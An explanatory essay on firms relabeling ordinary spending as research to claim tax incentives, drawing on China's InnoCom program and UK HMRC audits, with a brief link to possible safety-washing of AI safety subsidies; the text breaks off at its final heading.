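# Relabeling Ordinary Spending as Research to Capture Tax Incentives, and the Risk for AI Safety Subsidies

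## Why firms relabel ordinary spending as research

Many governments lower a firm's taxes when it spends money on research. Some firms respond by doing more research, while others relabel, which means they collect the tax benefit by reporting other spending as research without changing what they do. Relabeling costs the treasury money and produces no new knowledge. It also makes the figures that economists use to judge whether the incentive works less reliable. Firms could also relabel spending to collect proposed subsidies for work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), because these too would pay firms according to how they describe their spending.

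### What governments pay for, and how

The usual argument for subsidizing research is that it produces knowledge spillovers, the benefits that other firms and the public get from a discovery without paying the firm that made it. A pump maker that works out how to stop a seal corroding pays for all the research, but its rivals can then buy one pump and study it. So the firm does less research than would be best for society. Hall (2019), in *Tax Policy for Innovation*, traces this argument to work by the economists Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962. Arrow added that research is expensive to finance because it carries risks no insurer will take on and because outside investors know less about a project than the inventor does. Finance ministries use similar reasoning. The Government of Canada's *Report on Federal Tax Expenditures* (2021) justifies support by the gap between the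 social and private returns on research.

That argument supports subsidies for research but for little else, and not for expenses such as sales trips. Hall notes that the returns from new equipment or software arguably stay mostly with the firm that buys them, so these purchases need less subsidy.

Many governments fund research through grants instead. A tax incentive leaves the choice of projects to the firm. Hall and van Reenen (1999), in *How Effective are Fiscal Incentives for R&D?*, count this as both an attraction and a weakness, since a firm will fund its most profitable projects first, whatever their spillovers. More important for relabeling, the firm also decides what to call research. A grant agency reads a proposal before it pays, whereas a tax authority checks the firm's claim afterwards, if at all.

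The incentives come in three main forms. A tax credit is subtracted from the tax a firm owes and is usually a percentage of its qualifying expenditure (the spending that legally counts toward the incentive). At a credit rate of 25 percent, $100 of qualifying expenditure saves $25. A super-deduction lets the firm deduct more than 100 percent of its research spending from taxable profit. If the deduction is 150 percent and the tax rate is 20 percent, $100 of research spending brings an extra $50 of deductions, worth $10. The extra deduction is worth less when the tax rate is lower. Australia introduced a 150 percent deduction in 1985, and Hall and van Reenen show that the advantage shrank when the country later cut its corporate tax rate. The third form is a reduced tax rate, either on income from patents and similar property or on the whole profit of a firm that counts as research-intensive.

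A government also has to choose how the benefit grows with spending. In the simplest design, every dollar of research earns the same benefit, but most of the money then goes to research that firms would have done anyway. An incremental credit pays only for research above a base. But if the base is the firm's own recent spending, an extra dollar this year raises the base and shrinks the credit in later years. Hall reports that several countries, including the United States and France, have dropped or heavily modified such schemes.

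A threshold design has a notch, a point at which a small rise in reported research brings a large jump in the benefit. Take a firm with revenue of $100 million and profit of $10 million, in a country that cuts the tax rate from 25 to 15 percent once research reaches 3 percent of revenue. At $2.9 million of reported research the firm gets nothing. At $3 million it saves $1 million in tax. (The figures are invented, but China's reduced rate for high-technology firms has this shape.)

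### A definition that depends on judgment

All of these instruments need a rule for what research is. The international reference is a handbook for statisticians from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) defines research and experimental development as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to devise new applications of it. An activity has to meet five criteria at once:

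- **Novel.** In a business, the findings must be new to the firm and not already in use in its industry. Copying and reverse engineering do not count.
- **Creative.** The work pursues original ideas and goes beyond routine changes to a product.
- **Uncertain.** At the outset nobody can say precisely what will come out of it, or what it will cost in time and money.
- **Systematic.** Somebody planned the work, budgeted for it and kept records.
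- **Transferable or reproducible.** Other researchers could use or repeat the result, even if the firm keeps it secret and those researchers are all colleagues. A failed experiment still qualifies.

Many cases are easy to classify under these criteria. A blood test at a medical check-up is routine, while a special programme of blood tests on patients taking a new drug is research. But both may use the same laboratory, equipment and technician. They differ in purpose and novelty, which payslips and invoices don't record.

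The OECD manual sets rules for borderline cases. A prototype counts as research until the firm has tested it and made the necessary modifications; further copies do not count, even if the research staff build them. A pilot plant stops counting once it becomes a normal production unit, even if people still call it a pilot plant. Adjusting an automatic welder for speed does not count, nor does trouble-shooting, unless fixing the fault requires new research. For the first of a new line of nuclear power stations, only the additional cost of its experimental features counts, so someone has to estimate what an ordinary station would have cost. Aerospace and defence projects often have a stage between experimental development and routine preparation for production. The OECD concedes that the cut-off there is hard to define and asks for "engineering judgement", but the people best placed to exercise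 it work for the firm that receives the money.

The OECD wrote the manual for measurement, and tax law does not have to follow it. Hall and van Reenen compared national rules as of about 1995 and found that the definitions used for tax credits were often, though not always, somewhat narrower than the manual's. A narrower definition changes which work qualifies, but it still requires telling innovative work from routine work. Hall and van Reenen name this as one of the two main sources of administrative difficulty, along with research that a firm pays outsiders to do.

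### Five reasons reported research can rise

Suppose the pump maker's tax return reports $130,000 more research spending in the year after a tax credit takes effect: $100,000 for an engineer, $20,000 for travel and $10,000 for a software subscription. At least five things could explain the increase.

| Source of the rise | The engineer, the travel and the subscription | Change in actual research |
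|---|---|---|
| Real new research | The firm hires the engineer to develop a seal for a liquid that destroys existing seals, pays for trips to a test site and buys simulation software. | Up $130,000 |
| Moving resources into research | The firm takes an engineer off customer installations and puts the same salary, travel budget and software to work on the seal. | Up $130,000, with $130,000 less installation work |
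| Fuller counting | The engineer was developing the seal all along, but the firm had booked the costs under design. | None |
| Relabeling | The engineer still installs pumps, travels to customers and uses the software for routine drawings. The firm now reports all of it as research. | None |
| Invented expenses | The engineer does not exist, nobody travelled, and the software invoice is a fake. | None |

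The tax return looks the same in all five cases. The government wanted real new research. Moving resources, such as an engineer, from other work also produces research, but the other work no longer gets done. Fuller counting is lawful and probably common. The OECD says that small mechanical engineering firms usually have no research department and often record research under "design and drawing". A credit gives such a firm a reason to search its books for research it hadn't counted. The claim is correct, but the treasury pays without getting any extra research.

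Relabeled and invented expenses are both incorrect claims, but they leave very different evidence. An auditor can test an invented expense by asking for the payslip, the ticket and the supplier's record of the invoice. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about value-added tax. When the authority holds records of transactions between a firm and its business partners, the firm cannot easily make up "phantom" research expenses. Those records are much less useful against relabeling, because the firm really did employ the engineer or pay for the flight, and the dispute is about what the spending was for.

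In practice, a claim can also mix real research with relabeled spending. If an engineer spends one day a week on the seal and four on installations, only one-fifth of the salary is research spending, and a firm that claims all of it has relabeled the rest. Firms can relabel spending without intending to cheat. HMRC, the UK tax authority, uses the term "error and fraud" for everything from honest mistakes to deliberate deceit, and its *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) lists claiming costs that did not arise from qualifying research as a common error.

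### When relabeling pays

For a firm that does know what it is doing, the decision comes down to a short calculation. Let *s* be the benefit per dollar of reported research, *p* the probability that the tax authority detects a relabeled dollar, *f* the penalty as a fraction of the benefit, and *c* the cost of disguise per dollar: the consultant's fee, the rewritten job description, the timesheets. The firm receives *s*. With probability *p* it has to give *s* back and pay a penalty of *f* times *s* on top, so its expected loss from detection is *ps*(1 + *f*). It pays *c* either way. Relabeling is profitable on average when

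*s*(1 − *p*(1 + *f*)) > *c*

In a hypothetical case, the benefit is 25 cents per dollar (*s* = 0.25), the probability of detection is 10 percent (*p* = 0.10) and the penalty is 20 percent of the benefit (*f* = 0.20). Then *p*(1 + *f*) is 0.12, and the left-hand side is 0.25 × (1 − 0.12) = 0.22. The firm gains from relabeling if disguising a dollar of ordinary spending costs less than 22 cents. For the pump maker's $130,000, the benefit is $32,500 and the expected loss from detection is $3,900, so the firm profits if the disguise costs less than $28,600.

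The formula also allows a rough comparison of defenses. Doubling the penalty to 40 percent lowers the 22 cents only to 21.5, because the firm rarely pays it. Doubling the detection probability to 20 percent lowers it to 19. If disguise were free, detection would have to reach about 83 percent before relabeling stopped paying. So when detection rates are low, anything that makes disguise expensive deters relabeling more than a moderate penalty does.

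Actual values of *p* are hard to find. HMRC checked 10 percent of claims in 2022 to 2023 and 17 percent in 2023 to 2024, but an officer who checks a relabeled cost may still accept it. HMRC aims its checks at risky claims, so a crude claim is more likely to be caught than the average suggests. The audit rate in the United States was once far higher. Hall and van Reenen cite the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, as reporting that almost 80 percent of returns claiming the research credit were audited, which reduced the credits by about 20 percent on average. As for *f*, HMRC charges a penalty only for a lack of reasonable care or for deliberate behavior, so a firm with a defensible reading of a vague definition may risk only repayment with interest.

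Because the definition of research depends on judgment, it is vague. Vagueness lowers *p*, because an auditor cannot easily prove the firm wrong, and it lowers *c*, because the disguise need not be elaborate. Both vary with the kind of spending. The engineer's salary is easy to relabel, since engineers do sometimes do research, and the software is nearly as easy. A trip to a customer takes more explaining, and a firm that relabels its whole travel budget will probably attract attention. Firms therefore probably start with the costs that most resemble research and stop before their claims become absurd.

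A notch can make relabeling far more profitable. The firm in the earlier example is $100,000 short of a threshold worth $1 million, so each relabeled dollar that helps it reach the threshold brings $10 instead of 25 cents. With the same *p* and *f*, it could spend up to $8.80 disguising each dollar and still profit. But Chen and colleagues point out that a threshold scheme has fewer claimants than a credit open to every firm, so the authority can watch each one more closely.

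The model assumes that a firm cares only about expected money, but many managers are honest or dislike audits. It also leaves out prosecution and reputation. It shows when relabeling is tempting but cannot show how many firms relabel.

### Early warnings

Economists met the problem soon after the United States introduced its research credit in 1981. Robert Eisner, Steven Albert and Martin Sullivan published one of the first evaluations in 1984, and according to *R&D Tax Policy During the 1980s* they studied 592 firms over the years 1980 to 1982. They found little sign that the credit had increased corporate research spending. Part of the explanation may be that it offered so little. The credit was incremental, with a statutory rate of 25 percent, but a later study by Rosanne Altshuler put the average incentive for an extra dollar of research in 1981 at only 1.3 percent, once later credits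 and firms' tax positions entered the calculation. (At that rate relabeling barely pays either.)

A year later, Mansfield and Switzer (1985) studied Canada's incentives in *The effects of R&D tax credits and allowances in Canada*. Chen and colleagues cite both studies as early work that identified relabeling as an obstacle to measuring the effects of research incentives.

The effectiveness of a research tax credit is usually measured by dividing the additional research spending by the tax revenue lost. Hall and van Reenen surveyed the evidence up to 1999 and concluded that a dollar of tax credit stimulates about a dollar of additional research. But if a study relies on the spending that firms report, it counts relabeled dollars as additional research. If a quarter of the additional dollar were relabeled, the true return would be 75 cents, and researchers could not detect the difference from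 the reported total alone.

A subsidy for AI safety would face the same problems, and would also require distinguishing safety work (work intended to reduce the harm AI systems could cause) from capabilities work (work intended to make the systems more able or more useful). The engineer, the travel and the software would have to qualify as both research and safety work. A developer could use genuine research for safety-washing, which means presenting work or spending as a contribution to AI safety when it contributes little or nothing to it.

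## China's high-technology tax rate and relabeled administrative costs

On a tax return, relabeled spending looks the same as real research. Chinese accounts make it easier to detect because firms there record research within their administrative expenses, alongside office salaries, business travel and office equipment. When a firm relabels a travel bill as research, its other administrative expenses fall. Chen and colleagues used this pattern together with a tax cut that firms get only if their research spending is above a fixed threshold. They estimated that relabeled spending made up about a quarter of the research that large firms reported when they moved up to the threshold.

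### The InnoCom program

The tax cut comes from the InnoCom program, which taxes the profits of certified high-technology firms at 15 percent. Before 2008, the ordinary rate for Chinese-owned firms was 33 percent, and a firm had to spend more than 5 percent of its sales on research to qualify. In 2008 the government lowered the ordinary rate to 25 percent and replaced the single threshold with three: 6 percent for firms with annual sales under 50 million yuan (about $7.75 million), 4 percent for firms with sales up to 200 million yuan, and 3 percent for larger firms.

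Suppose a firm has sales of 300 million yuan, profit of 30 million and research spending of 7.5 million, which is 2.5 percent of sales. At the ordinary rate it pays 7.5 million yuan in tax. If it moves 1.5 million yuan of office salaries and travel into its research account, its reported research rises to 9 million yuan, or 3 percent of sales. Profit stays the same, because the firm was already deducting those costs, but the tax bill drops to 4.5 million. The firm saves 3 million yuan, or 2 yuan for every yuan it relabels.

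The firm could instead spend another 1.5 million yuan on real research. Its profit would fall to 28.5 million, and after tax at 15 percent it would keep 24.225 million, compared with 22.5 million if it stayed below the threshold. So the tax cut more than pays for the research. But if the firm relabels existing spending, it keeps 25.5 million, which is 1.275 million more than if it did the research, less the cost of disguising the spending and whatever the research would have earned later.

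After the reform, a firm had to meet the certification criteria over the previous three accounting years, so relabeling in a single year might not be enough. At least 60 percent of its sales had to come from high-technology products, 30 percent of its staff needed college degrees and 10 percent had to work in research. The 2008 rules from the science and finance ministries and the tax administration, *关于印发《高新技术企业认定管理办法》的通知*, also require a firm to base its business on its own core intellectual property. Chen and colleagues regard the product and staffing criteria as soft, since firms can influence which products count as high-technology and the tax authority has trouble verifying who works where. Still, these criteria make certification more expensive, and some firms that spend almost enough on research never apply.

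### Firms gather at the thresholds

The study uses tax records of Chinese manufacturers for 2008 to 2011, about 300,000 firms a year, and a separate survey of manufacturers for 2006 and 2007. Only 8 percent of the firms in the tax records reported any research. In 2011, the number of firms spiked at research intensities (research as a share of sales) of 3, 4 and 6 percent, a pattern economists call bunching. If the thresholds had no influence, the number would decline smoothly as research intensity rises.

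Each size group bunched only at its own threshold, with small firms at 6 percent, medium firms at 4 and large firms at 3. A preference for round numbers would not produce this pattern. In the 2006 and 2007 data, when 5 percent was the only threshold, firms bunched there instead. Large foreign-owned firms already had low tax rates before the reform, so they had little use for InnoCom and showed no clear bunching. After they lost those rates in 2008, they bunched at 3 percent like other large firms.

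To measure how much research the program added, Chen and colleagues estimated what firms would have reported without it. They sorted firms into narrow bins by research intensity, counted the firms in each bin, and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out a zone around the threshold where firms might have changed their reports because of the tax cut. Extending the curve through that zone gives the counterfactual distribution, an estimate of how many firms would have been in each bin without the threshold. They chose the edges of the zone so that the number of firms missing below the threshold equaled the surplus above it. For large firms in 2009, the zone began at 0.9 percent of sales, which implies that some firms more than tripled their reported research to reach 3 percent.

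Reported research in 2011 was higher than in the counterfactual distribution, by an estimated 10 percent for small firms, 17 percent for medium firms and 25 percent for large firms. These averages include many firms inside the zone that did not respond. About 80 percent of the small firms that could have moved up to the threshold stayed below it, as did half of the large ones. The 2011 estimate for medium firms is imprecise, with a standard error of almost 10 percentage points, but the 2009 estimate is about the same size and much more precise.

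The method assumes that firms outside the zone did not react to the program and that the true distribution is smooth. Chen and colleagues checked the smoothness assumption by using the large foreign-owned firms from before 2008, which had little reason to bunch, to help draw the curve, and they got similar results.

### What happens to other administrative expenses

All of these increases are in reported research. To look for relabeling, Chen and colleagues subtracted research from each firm's total administrative expenses, divided the remainder by sales and plotted the result against research intensity. Each yuan that a firm relabels as research lowers its other reported administrative expenses by one yuan, whereas a firm that reaches its threshold by hiring researchers has no need to cut those expenses. If the firm in the example had 15 million yuan of other administrative expenses, it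 would report 13.5 million after relabeling, and the ratio would fall from 5 to 4.5 percent of sales.

The ratio drops abruptly at the threshold in all three size groups. For large firms, the drop is 0.8 percent of sales, or 26 percent of the research spending they need to qualify. The table lists the drops beside the increases in reported research. Its last-column figures for small and medium firms come from dividing the rounded numbers.

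| Annual sales | Research threshold | Rise in reported research near the threshold, 2011 | Drop in other administrative expenses | Drop as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 million yuan | 6% of sales | 10% | 1.4% of sales | about 23% |
| 50 to 200 million yuan | 4% of sales | 17% | 1.3% of sales | about 33% |
| Over 200 million yuan | 3% of sales | 25% | 0.8% of sales | 26% |

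When Chen and colleagues looked at one size group around another group's threshold, they found no drop. They also found no sign that firms under-reported sales to raise their research intensity, or overstated sales to enter a larger size class with a lower threshold, perhaps because the tax authority has invoices from firms' trading partners and because managers' superiors judge them partly on sales. Costs outside the administrative category did not change at the thresholds either.

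Chen and colleagues acknowledge that firms moving resources into research, or counting their research more fully, could also explain part of the drop. Fuller counting is plausible in China. *秦皇岛市研发经费现状透析及进阶策略研究* (苑, 2025), a study of the city of Qinhuangdao, compares how the statistical, accounting, tax and science authorities define research spending, and finds that some firms confused the definitions or chose to report on a narrow basis. Such a firm could raise its reported research spending just by reading the rules more carefully.

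Firms on the two sides of a threshold may also differ in other ways. They choose whether to join the program, and more productive firms might have lower office costs anyway. So the 0.8 percent is not an estimate of the program's effect. Chen and colleagues estimated that effect with a separate method and found that the program did reduce other administrative expenses.

### From the drop to 24.2 percent

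To estimate how much an individual firm relabels, Chen and colleagues modeled the firm's decision. In the model, a firm first works out how much research it would do at the ordinary tax rate. It then compares the value of doing that amount with the value of reporting exactly the threshold amount and paying the 15 percent rate. If it chooses the threshold, it can make up the difference with real research, relabeled spending or both.

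Real research raises the firm's later productivity, but it costs money, and it costs more for a firm with few good projects. Relabeling saves that money at the risk of punishment. If *δ* is the relabeled share of reported research, the expected cost of relabeling for each reported yuan is

(e^(*ηδ*) − 1) / *η*

where *η* determines how quickly the cost climbs. Chen and colleagues estimate *η* at about 6.8. At that value, relabeling half of reported research costs more than six times as much as relabeling a quarter, so a small exaggeration is cheap and a large one is very expensive.

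Nobody can observe *η* directly. Chen and colleagues simulated 30,000 firms and adjusted *η* and four other parameters until the simulated firms resembled the large firms in the tax records. The simulation had to reproduce the spread of research intensities, the higher productivity of firms above the threshold and the drop in other administrative expenses. The drop helps to estimate *η* because a lower cost of relabeling would make the simulated drop larger.

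The simulated firms relabel an average of 24.2 percent of the research they report. The share is 4.3 percent for a firm at the tenth percentile and 42.3 percent for one at the ninetieth. It is highest among firms that find real research hardest to expand. In this model, only firms that move up to the threshold have a reason to relabel, so the average does not apply to all the research that Chinese firms report.

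The 24.2 percent is close to the 26 percent in the table, but this is not independent confirmation, because the drop in administrative expenses does by far the most to determine *η*. If part of the drop came from real changes rather than relabeling, the relabeled share should be lower. Chen and colleagues reran the model assuming that a quarter of the drop came from real changes. The estimated cost of relabeling rose slightly, and the other estimates hardly changed. But the tax records do not show whether the right figure is a quarter or a half.

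The estimate of a quarter is a share of all reported research, although Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) described it as a share of the increase in the introduction to a working-paper version that they revised in 2020. In the model, the median firm that moves up to the threshold increases its real research by 16.4 percent. A large firm with that increase and the average relabeled share would report research of 3 percent of sales, of which 2.27 points would be real, up from 1.95. Its reported research would rise by 1.05 points, and relabeling would account for 0.73 of them, or about 70 percent. This result is rough because it combines an average with a median. The government pays to get an increase, so the 70 percent figure is arguably more useful for judging the program.

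Relabeling also distorts estimates of research productivity. The model implies that doubling real research raises a firm's productivity by 9 percent. Relabeled salaries and travel add nothing to productivity, so a study that treats all reported research as real will underestimate how productive Chinese research is.

### Thresholds against proportional credits

Chen and colleagues conclude that when relabeling is common, a threshold can be a cheaper way to get real research than a proportional credit, although economists usually advise against such thresholds, known as notches.

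Their alternative to InnoCom is a 20 percent credit on research spending above a base amount, modeled loosely on the American credit. They compare the two policies by a cost ratio, which is roughly the yuan of tax the government gives up for each additional yuan of real research. InnoCom's ratio is about 2.5. The credit's ratio is 0.15 if no firms relabel, but 4.13 if they relabel 24 percent of the research they report. The two policies' ratios are equal when firms claiming the credit relabel 13.85 percent.

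The credit deteriorates this quickly because relabeled spending far exceeds the small amount of new research. Suppose a firm spends 100 yuan on research and the credit applies only to spending above that amount. The credit leads the firm to spend 1.2 yuan more. After the model's tax adjustments, the credit is worth 15 percent, so an honest claim costs the government 0.18 yuan. If 24 percent of the firm's reported research is relabeled, it reports about 133 yuan and collects the credit on the extra 33. The government then pays about 5 yuan for the same 1.2 yuan of new research.

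The 1.2 yuan in that example comes from working Chen and colleagues' formula backwards from their ratio of 4.13. It implies that the credit barely increases real research in their simulation. A larger response would reverse the result. If the credit raised real research by 2 percent, it would cost about the same as InnoCom, even with 24 percent relabeled. If it raised real research by 15 percent, its cost ratio would be about 0.5. The simulated response is tiny because their estimates imply that Chinese firms find it hard to expand research. The evidence that Hall and van Reenen surveyed, mostly from richer countries, suggests a bigger response, although relabeling may have inflated the estimates.

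Chen and colleagues also had to assume how much relabeling would occur under the credit. If credit claimants faced the same cost of relabeling as InnoCom firms, they would not relabel at all in the simulation, and the credit would easily outperform InnoCom. Chen and colleagues lowered the cost until claimants relabeled 24 percent, reasoning that a tax authority can watch InnoCom's smaller group of firms more closely.

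InnoCom's procedures give this some support. Firms have to apply, undergo a special audit and accept regular checks afterwards. Since 2008, the tax and finance authorities have taken part in certification alongside the science ministry. But audits can be lax even when few firms are audited. The official guidelines for the rules as revised in 2016, *高新技术企业认定管理工作指引*, let a firm choose and hire the accountants or tax agents who audit its research spending. The auditing firm must be at least three years old, have at least 20 staff and have had no bad record in the past three years. Even so, an auditor who finds too much relabeling may lose a client. Provincial bodies then handle the certification. The guidelines are later than the tax records in the study, so they do not undermine the estimates for 2008 to 2011, but they weaken the case for treating InnoCom's audits as a strong defense in later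 years.

The 2016 revision may also have reduced how closely each firm is audited by adding more firms to monitor. The law firm Sheppard Mullin, in *Revisions to Measure for Certification of High and New Technology Enterprise*, notes that the revision lowered certain qualification thresholds and widened the range of eligible technology to help smaller companies. Simulations by Chen and colleagues suggest that easier thresholds also attract less productive firms with more reason to relabel.

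A government could also require InnoCom's application and audit for a proportional credit, and it could concentrate its checks on the riskiest claims, as HMRC does. The comparison therefore mixes two differences, whether the benefit has a threshold and how intensively claims are checked, and the argument for thresholds depends heavily on the checking.

In the simulations, threshold schemes work best with a high threshold and a modest tax cut. A 6 percent threshold for large firms with a 17 percent tax rate would produce about as much real research as the existing 3 percent threshold and 15 percent rate, at lower cost, because it attracts firms with better projects. Bigger tax cuts encourage relabeling. At a 6 percent threshold, lowering the preferential rate from 21 to 10 percent adds almost 10 percentage points to the relabeled share.

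InnoCom can be a good policy despite relabeling if research benefits other firms enough. Chen and colleagues calculate that if research did not benefit other firms, the program would reduce welfare by 0.14 percent, almost entirely because of what firms spend on certification and relabeling. The program breaks even if a firm's productivity rises by 6.9 percent when all research-performing firms double their research. Other economists estimate this spillover at about 20 percent. At that level, InnoCom is worthwhile even with a quarter of the research relabeled.

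### The super-deduction

China also has a proportional incentive, a super-deduction for research spending. A handbook from Changzhou's science and tax bureaus, *企业研发费用加计扣除政策辅导手册（2019 版）* (2019), describes it as the technology tax incentive that reaches the most firms. According to the handbook, the government raised the extra deduction for small technology firms from 50 to 75 percent of research spending for 2017 to 2019. In March 2021 the State Council, China's cabinet, decided to raise the deduction for manufacturers, according to a guide for manufacturers from the Guangdong tax bureau (广东省税务局).

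For a firm that pays tax at 25 percent, a 50 percent extra deduction is worth 0.125 yuan for each yuan of reported research, and a 75 percent deduction is worth 0.1875 yuan. At InnoCom's 15 percent rate, the same deductions are worth 0.075 and 0.1125 yuan. These amounts are far less than the 2 yuan per relabeled yuan in the InnoCom example, but the firm gets the deduction on every yuan it reports, without having to reach a threshold. It also has no reason to stop at a particular figure, so there is no bunching to measure and the method used for InnoCom does not work here.

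In the second half of 2022, tax authorities in some regions began special inspections of super-deduction claims. The accounting firm KPMG, in *面对监管环境的变化，企业需提升享受研发税收优惠的合规水平* (2023), listed the weaknesses that inspectors found. Firms had not clearly separated research from other activities or research spending from production costs. They had divided shared costs without a reasonable basis and claimed research hours that did not match employees' jobs. Their supporting documents were repetitive and thin. KPMG sells advice on such claims and gives no figures for how common each fault was, but its list is a good guide to where relabeling is easiest. The InnoCom test could miss relabeled production costs, because a firm that relabels them leaves its other administrative expenses unchanged. Chen and colleagues found no shift in production costs at the InnoCom thresholds, but a firm claiming the super-deduction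 may relabel costs from different accounts.

More recent cases show what firms have tried to pass off as research:

- **Wages.** In August 2025 the State Taxation Administration published two cases from the electric-vehicle, battery and solar industries, its first from that sector. A report from the state news agency Xinhua in Zhengzhou Daily (2025) says that some companies had claimed the wages of people who did not work directly on research.
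- **Gold.** The metals-news service SMM, in *After over 80 million yuan worth of gold was invested in R&D* (2025), reported on a Shenzhen company, Kingsda Applied Materials, that had falsely listed gold among its research expenses. The case came from the tax administration's website.
- **Bought-in technology.** According to GMT8 Press (2026), the company Tibet Huaye Pharmaceutical Technology disguised outsourced technology as research that it had commissioned, and underpaid 9.99 million yuan in tax over 2020 to 2023.

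Wages are the hardest of these to police. An inspector can ask where 80 million yuan of gold went or read the contract for a technology purchase, but the only record of an employee's research hours may be a timesheet. The tax authority started the gold and technology cases from what it calls tax big data, which is probably more useful for catching false claims about large purchases than about a few hours of an engineer's week.

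There is a national total for recoveries, but none for research alone. The tax administration said at a briefing in April 2026 that in 2025 it had checked 4,865 companies suspected of wrongly claiming tax preferences and recovered 19 billion yuan, or about 3.9 million yuan per company, according to 盧's report for a Hong Kong news site, *中國稅務總局聯動八部門查稅 明星網紅、黃金珠寶成重點整治領域*. The total covers tax preferences of every kind, and inspectors presumably chose suspicious companies, so it cannot be used to estimate a rate of relabeling.

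In the Tibet Huaye case, the tax bureau demanded 17.16 million yuan in back taxes, late fees and fines, about 1.7 times the tax the company had underpaid. Under the simple formula for when relabeling pays, a firm that faced the same terms and could disguise its spending at no cost would gain on average unless the authority caught it at least 58 percent of the time.

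## The United Kingdom's tax relief for small firms and the crackdown on it

The United Kingdom has more direct evidence than China, where the estimates rely on a pattern in company accounts and a model of why firms produce it. HMRC audited a random sample of research claims and concluded that error and fraud made up 24.4 percent of the relief in its scheme for small and medium-sized companies in 2020 to 2021. Most of the incorrect claims showed no sign of deliberate fraud. Agents had persuaded businesses such as restaurants to claim, other companies had misjudged what counts as research, and HMRC had few staff to check claims.

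### Cash for companies without profits

A super-deduction brings no immediate benefit to a company that has no profit to tax, and many young research companies have none. The UK scheme therefore let a loss-making company exchange its tax loss for cash. Until April 2023, a company that spent £100 on research could deduct that £100 plus an extra £130, so a company with no income had a tax loss of £230. If it gave up the right to deduct that loss from later profits, HMRC paid it 14.5 percent of the loss, or £33.35. The extra deduction saved a profitable company £24.70 in tax at the 19 percent rate of the time.

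A café that had never earned enough to pay tax could collect a third of whatever spending it reported as research. Larger companies used a separate, less generous credit, the research and development expenditure credit (RDEC).

HMRC had little capacity to question these claims. According to a news article from the chartered accountants' institute, ICAEW's *HMRC* (2023), companies made 43,665 claims in 2015 to 2016 and 89,300 in 2020 to 2021. About 100 people at HMRC worked on research compliance in the later year, or roughly one for every 900 claims. Before August 2023, around half of claimants sent no additional information with their claim, so an officer might see a spending total and no description of the project. To pay genuine claimants quickly, HMRC aims to process 85 percent of claims within 40 days. It generally has 12 months to open a check, so it often pays before checking.

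### Agents on commission

HMRC uses an invented restaurant to illustrate how agents sell ineligible claims. An agent who knows little about the business asks a few questions and suggests that recipe development qualifies as research. The restaurant receives £4,000 in relief and pays the agent £1,600. A year later, HMRC tells the restaurant that the claim was ineligible and that it must repay the £4,000 with interest. Unless it recovers the agent's fee, the restaurant is £1,600 worse off than if it had never claimed.

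At the rates before April 2023, a loss-making restaurant could receive £4,000 by reporting only about £12,000 of research spending, which could be part of a chef's salary. The chef is real and does develop recipes, but UK rules require an advance in science or technology, which a new recipe rarely provides.

The agent has more reason than the restaurant to file a doubtful claim. A restaurant that knows its claim is doubtful keeps £2,400 if HMRC never catches it and loses the £1,600 fee if HMRC does. Leaving aside interest and penalties, it gains on average if the chance of detection is below 60 percent. The agent keeps £1,600 in either case, provided HMRC pays before it checks, so it earns the most by filing as many claims as possible.

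HMRC's list of businesses at risk from such agents also includes care homes, childcare providers, personal trainers, shops and pubs. In July 2023 HMRC wrote to about 7,500 care-home companies to explain what qualifies and warn them about agents who offer speculative claims for a high commission. HMRC does not regulate tax agents, but some advertised their services as HMRC-approved, and HMRC has worked with the advertising regulator to remove those advertisements. Agents could also have HMRC pay a client's relief into the agent's own bank account. More than 90 percent of the claims that were fraudulent or showed markers of fraud used such an account.

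### What the random audits found

In 2022 to 2023, 71 percent of HMRC's ordinary checks led to a correction. Officers choose claims that look risky for these checks, so the figure cannot be used to estimate how common errors are among all claims. For its random enquiry program, HMRC instead inspects a representative sample of small companies' claims in detail.

HMRC published the first results in July 2023. ICAEW reported that HMRC had previously put error and fraud across both schemes at 3.6 percent of the relief's cost, or £336 million, and that the new estimate for 2020 to 2021 was 16.7 percent, or £1.13 billion. These figures are shares of different totals, about £9.3 billion and £6.7 billion, so the estimated loss rose less than the percentages suggest, though it still more than tripled.

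A quarter of the sampled claims contained no qualifying research. In another 19 percent, the company had done some research but claimed too much, and in 2 percent, the company made a genuine claim but misread a technical point of the law. HMRC found signs of fraud in fewer than 10 percent of claims.

In the second round, which covered 2021 to 2022, 30 percent of claims contained no qualifying research, 21 percent were partly wrong and 49 percent were correct. HMRC had improved its method, so the rise from 25 to 30 percent does not show that companies behaved worse.

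Among accommodation and catering companies, which include restaurants, 57 percent of claims contained no qualifying research, and 91 percent of the relief claimed was incorrect. But this came to only about £20 million, less than 2 percent of the incorrect relief in the small-company scheme. The information sector, which includes software companies, accounted for £410 million, almost a third of the incorrect relief, although only 22 percent of the sector's relief was incorrect. HMRC can dismiss claims for recipe development fairly quickly, but software developers sometimes do research, and companies have gone to the tax tribunals over whether their work qualifies.

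Small claims were also wrong more often, but larger claims accounted for most of the incorrect relief. Claims for less than £100,000 of spending made up 58 percent of all claims but only about 15 percent of the incorrect relief, while almost two-thirds came from claims for between £100,000 and £1 million. Similarly, 46 percent of first-time claims contained no qualifying research, compared with 25 percent of the others, yet companies that had claimed before accounted for more than three-quarters of the incorrect relief. Checking only small, first-time claims would therefore miss most of the incorrect relief.

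The evidence on specialist research agents is mixed. In 2020 to 2021, 25 percent of the relief was incorrect in claims with a specialist and 24 percent in claims without one. A year later the gap was wider, at 28 and 21 percent. For claims with £100,000 to £250,000 of spending, the figures were 57 and 11 percent, but between £10,000 and £20,000 the incorrect share was higher without a specialist. The figures for individual spending brackets seem very noisy. In claims for under £10,000 of spending, the incorrect share fell from 78 percent in the first round to 37 percent in the second.

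A company without a specialist may also have had an ordinary accountant, since over 90 percent of claimants authorize some kind of agent. Specialists may seek out companies that do little research. The audits therefore don't show how many incorrect claims the specialists caused. But removing the specialists would not have solved the problem, because a fifth of the relief claimed without them was incorrect.

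The estimates may also be too high because HMRC records an abandoned claim as an error even if it was valid. ICAEW cites reports that some companies abandon claims because defending them would cost more than they are worth. This probably happens most with small claims, which limits the effect on the overall estimate. If every pound counted as incorrect in claims for less than £100,000 of spending had been valid, the error rate for 2021 to 2022 would fall by only about four percentage points. But a company with a larger claim might also give up after months of letters, and HMRC does not say how many did.

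### How much of this was relabeling

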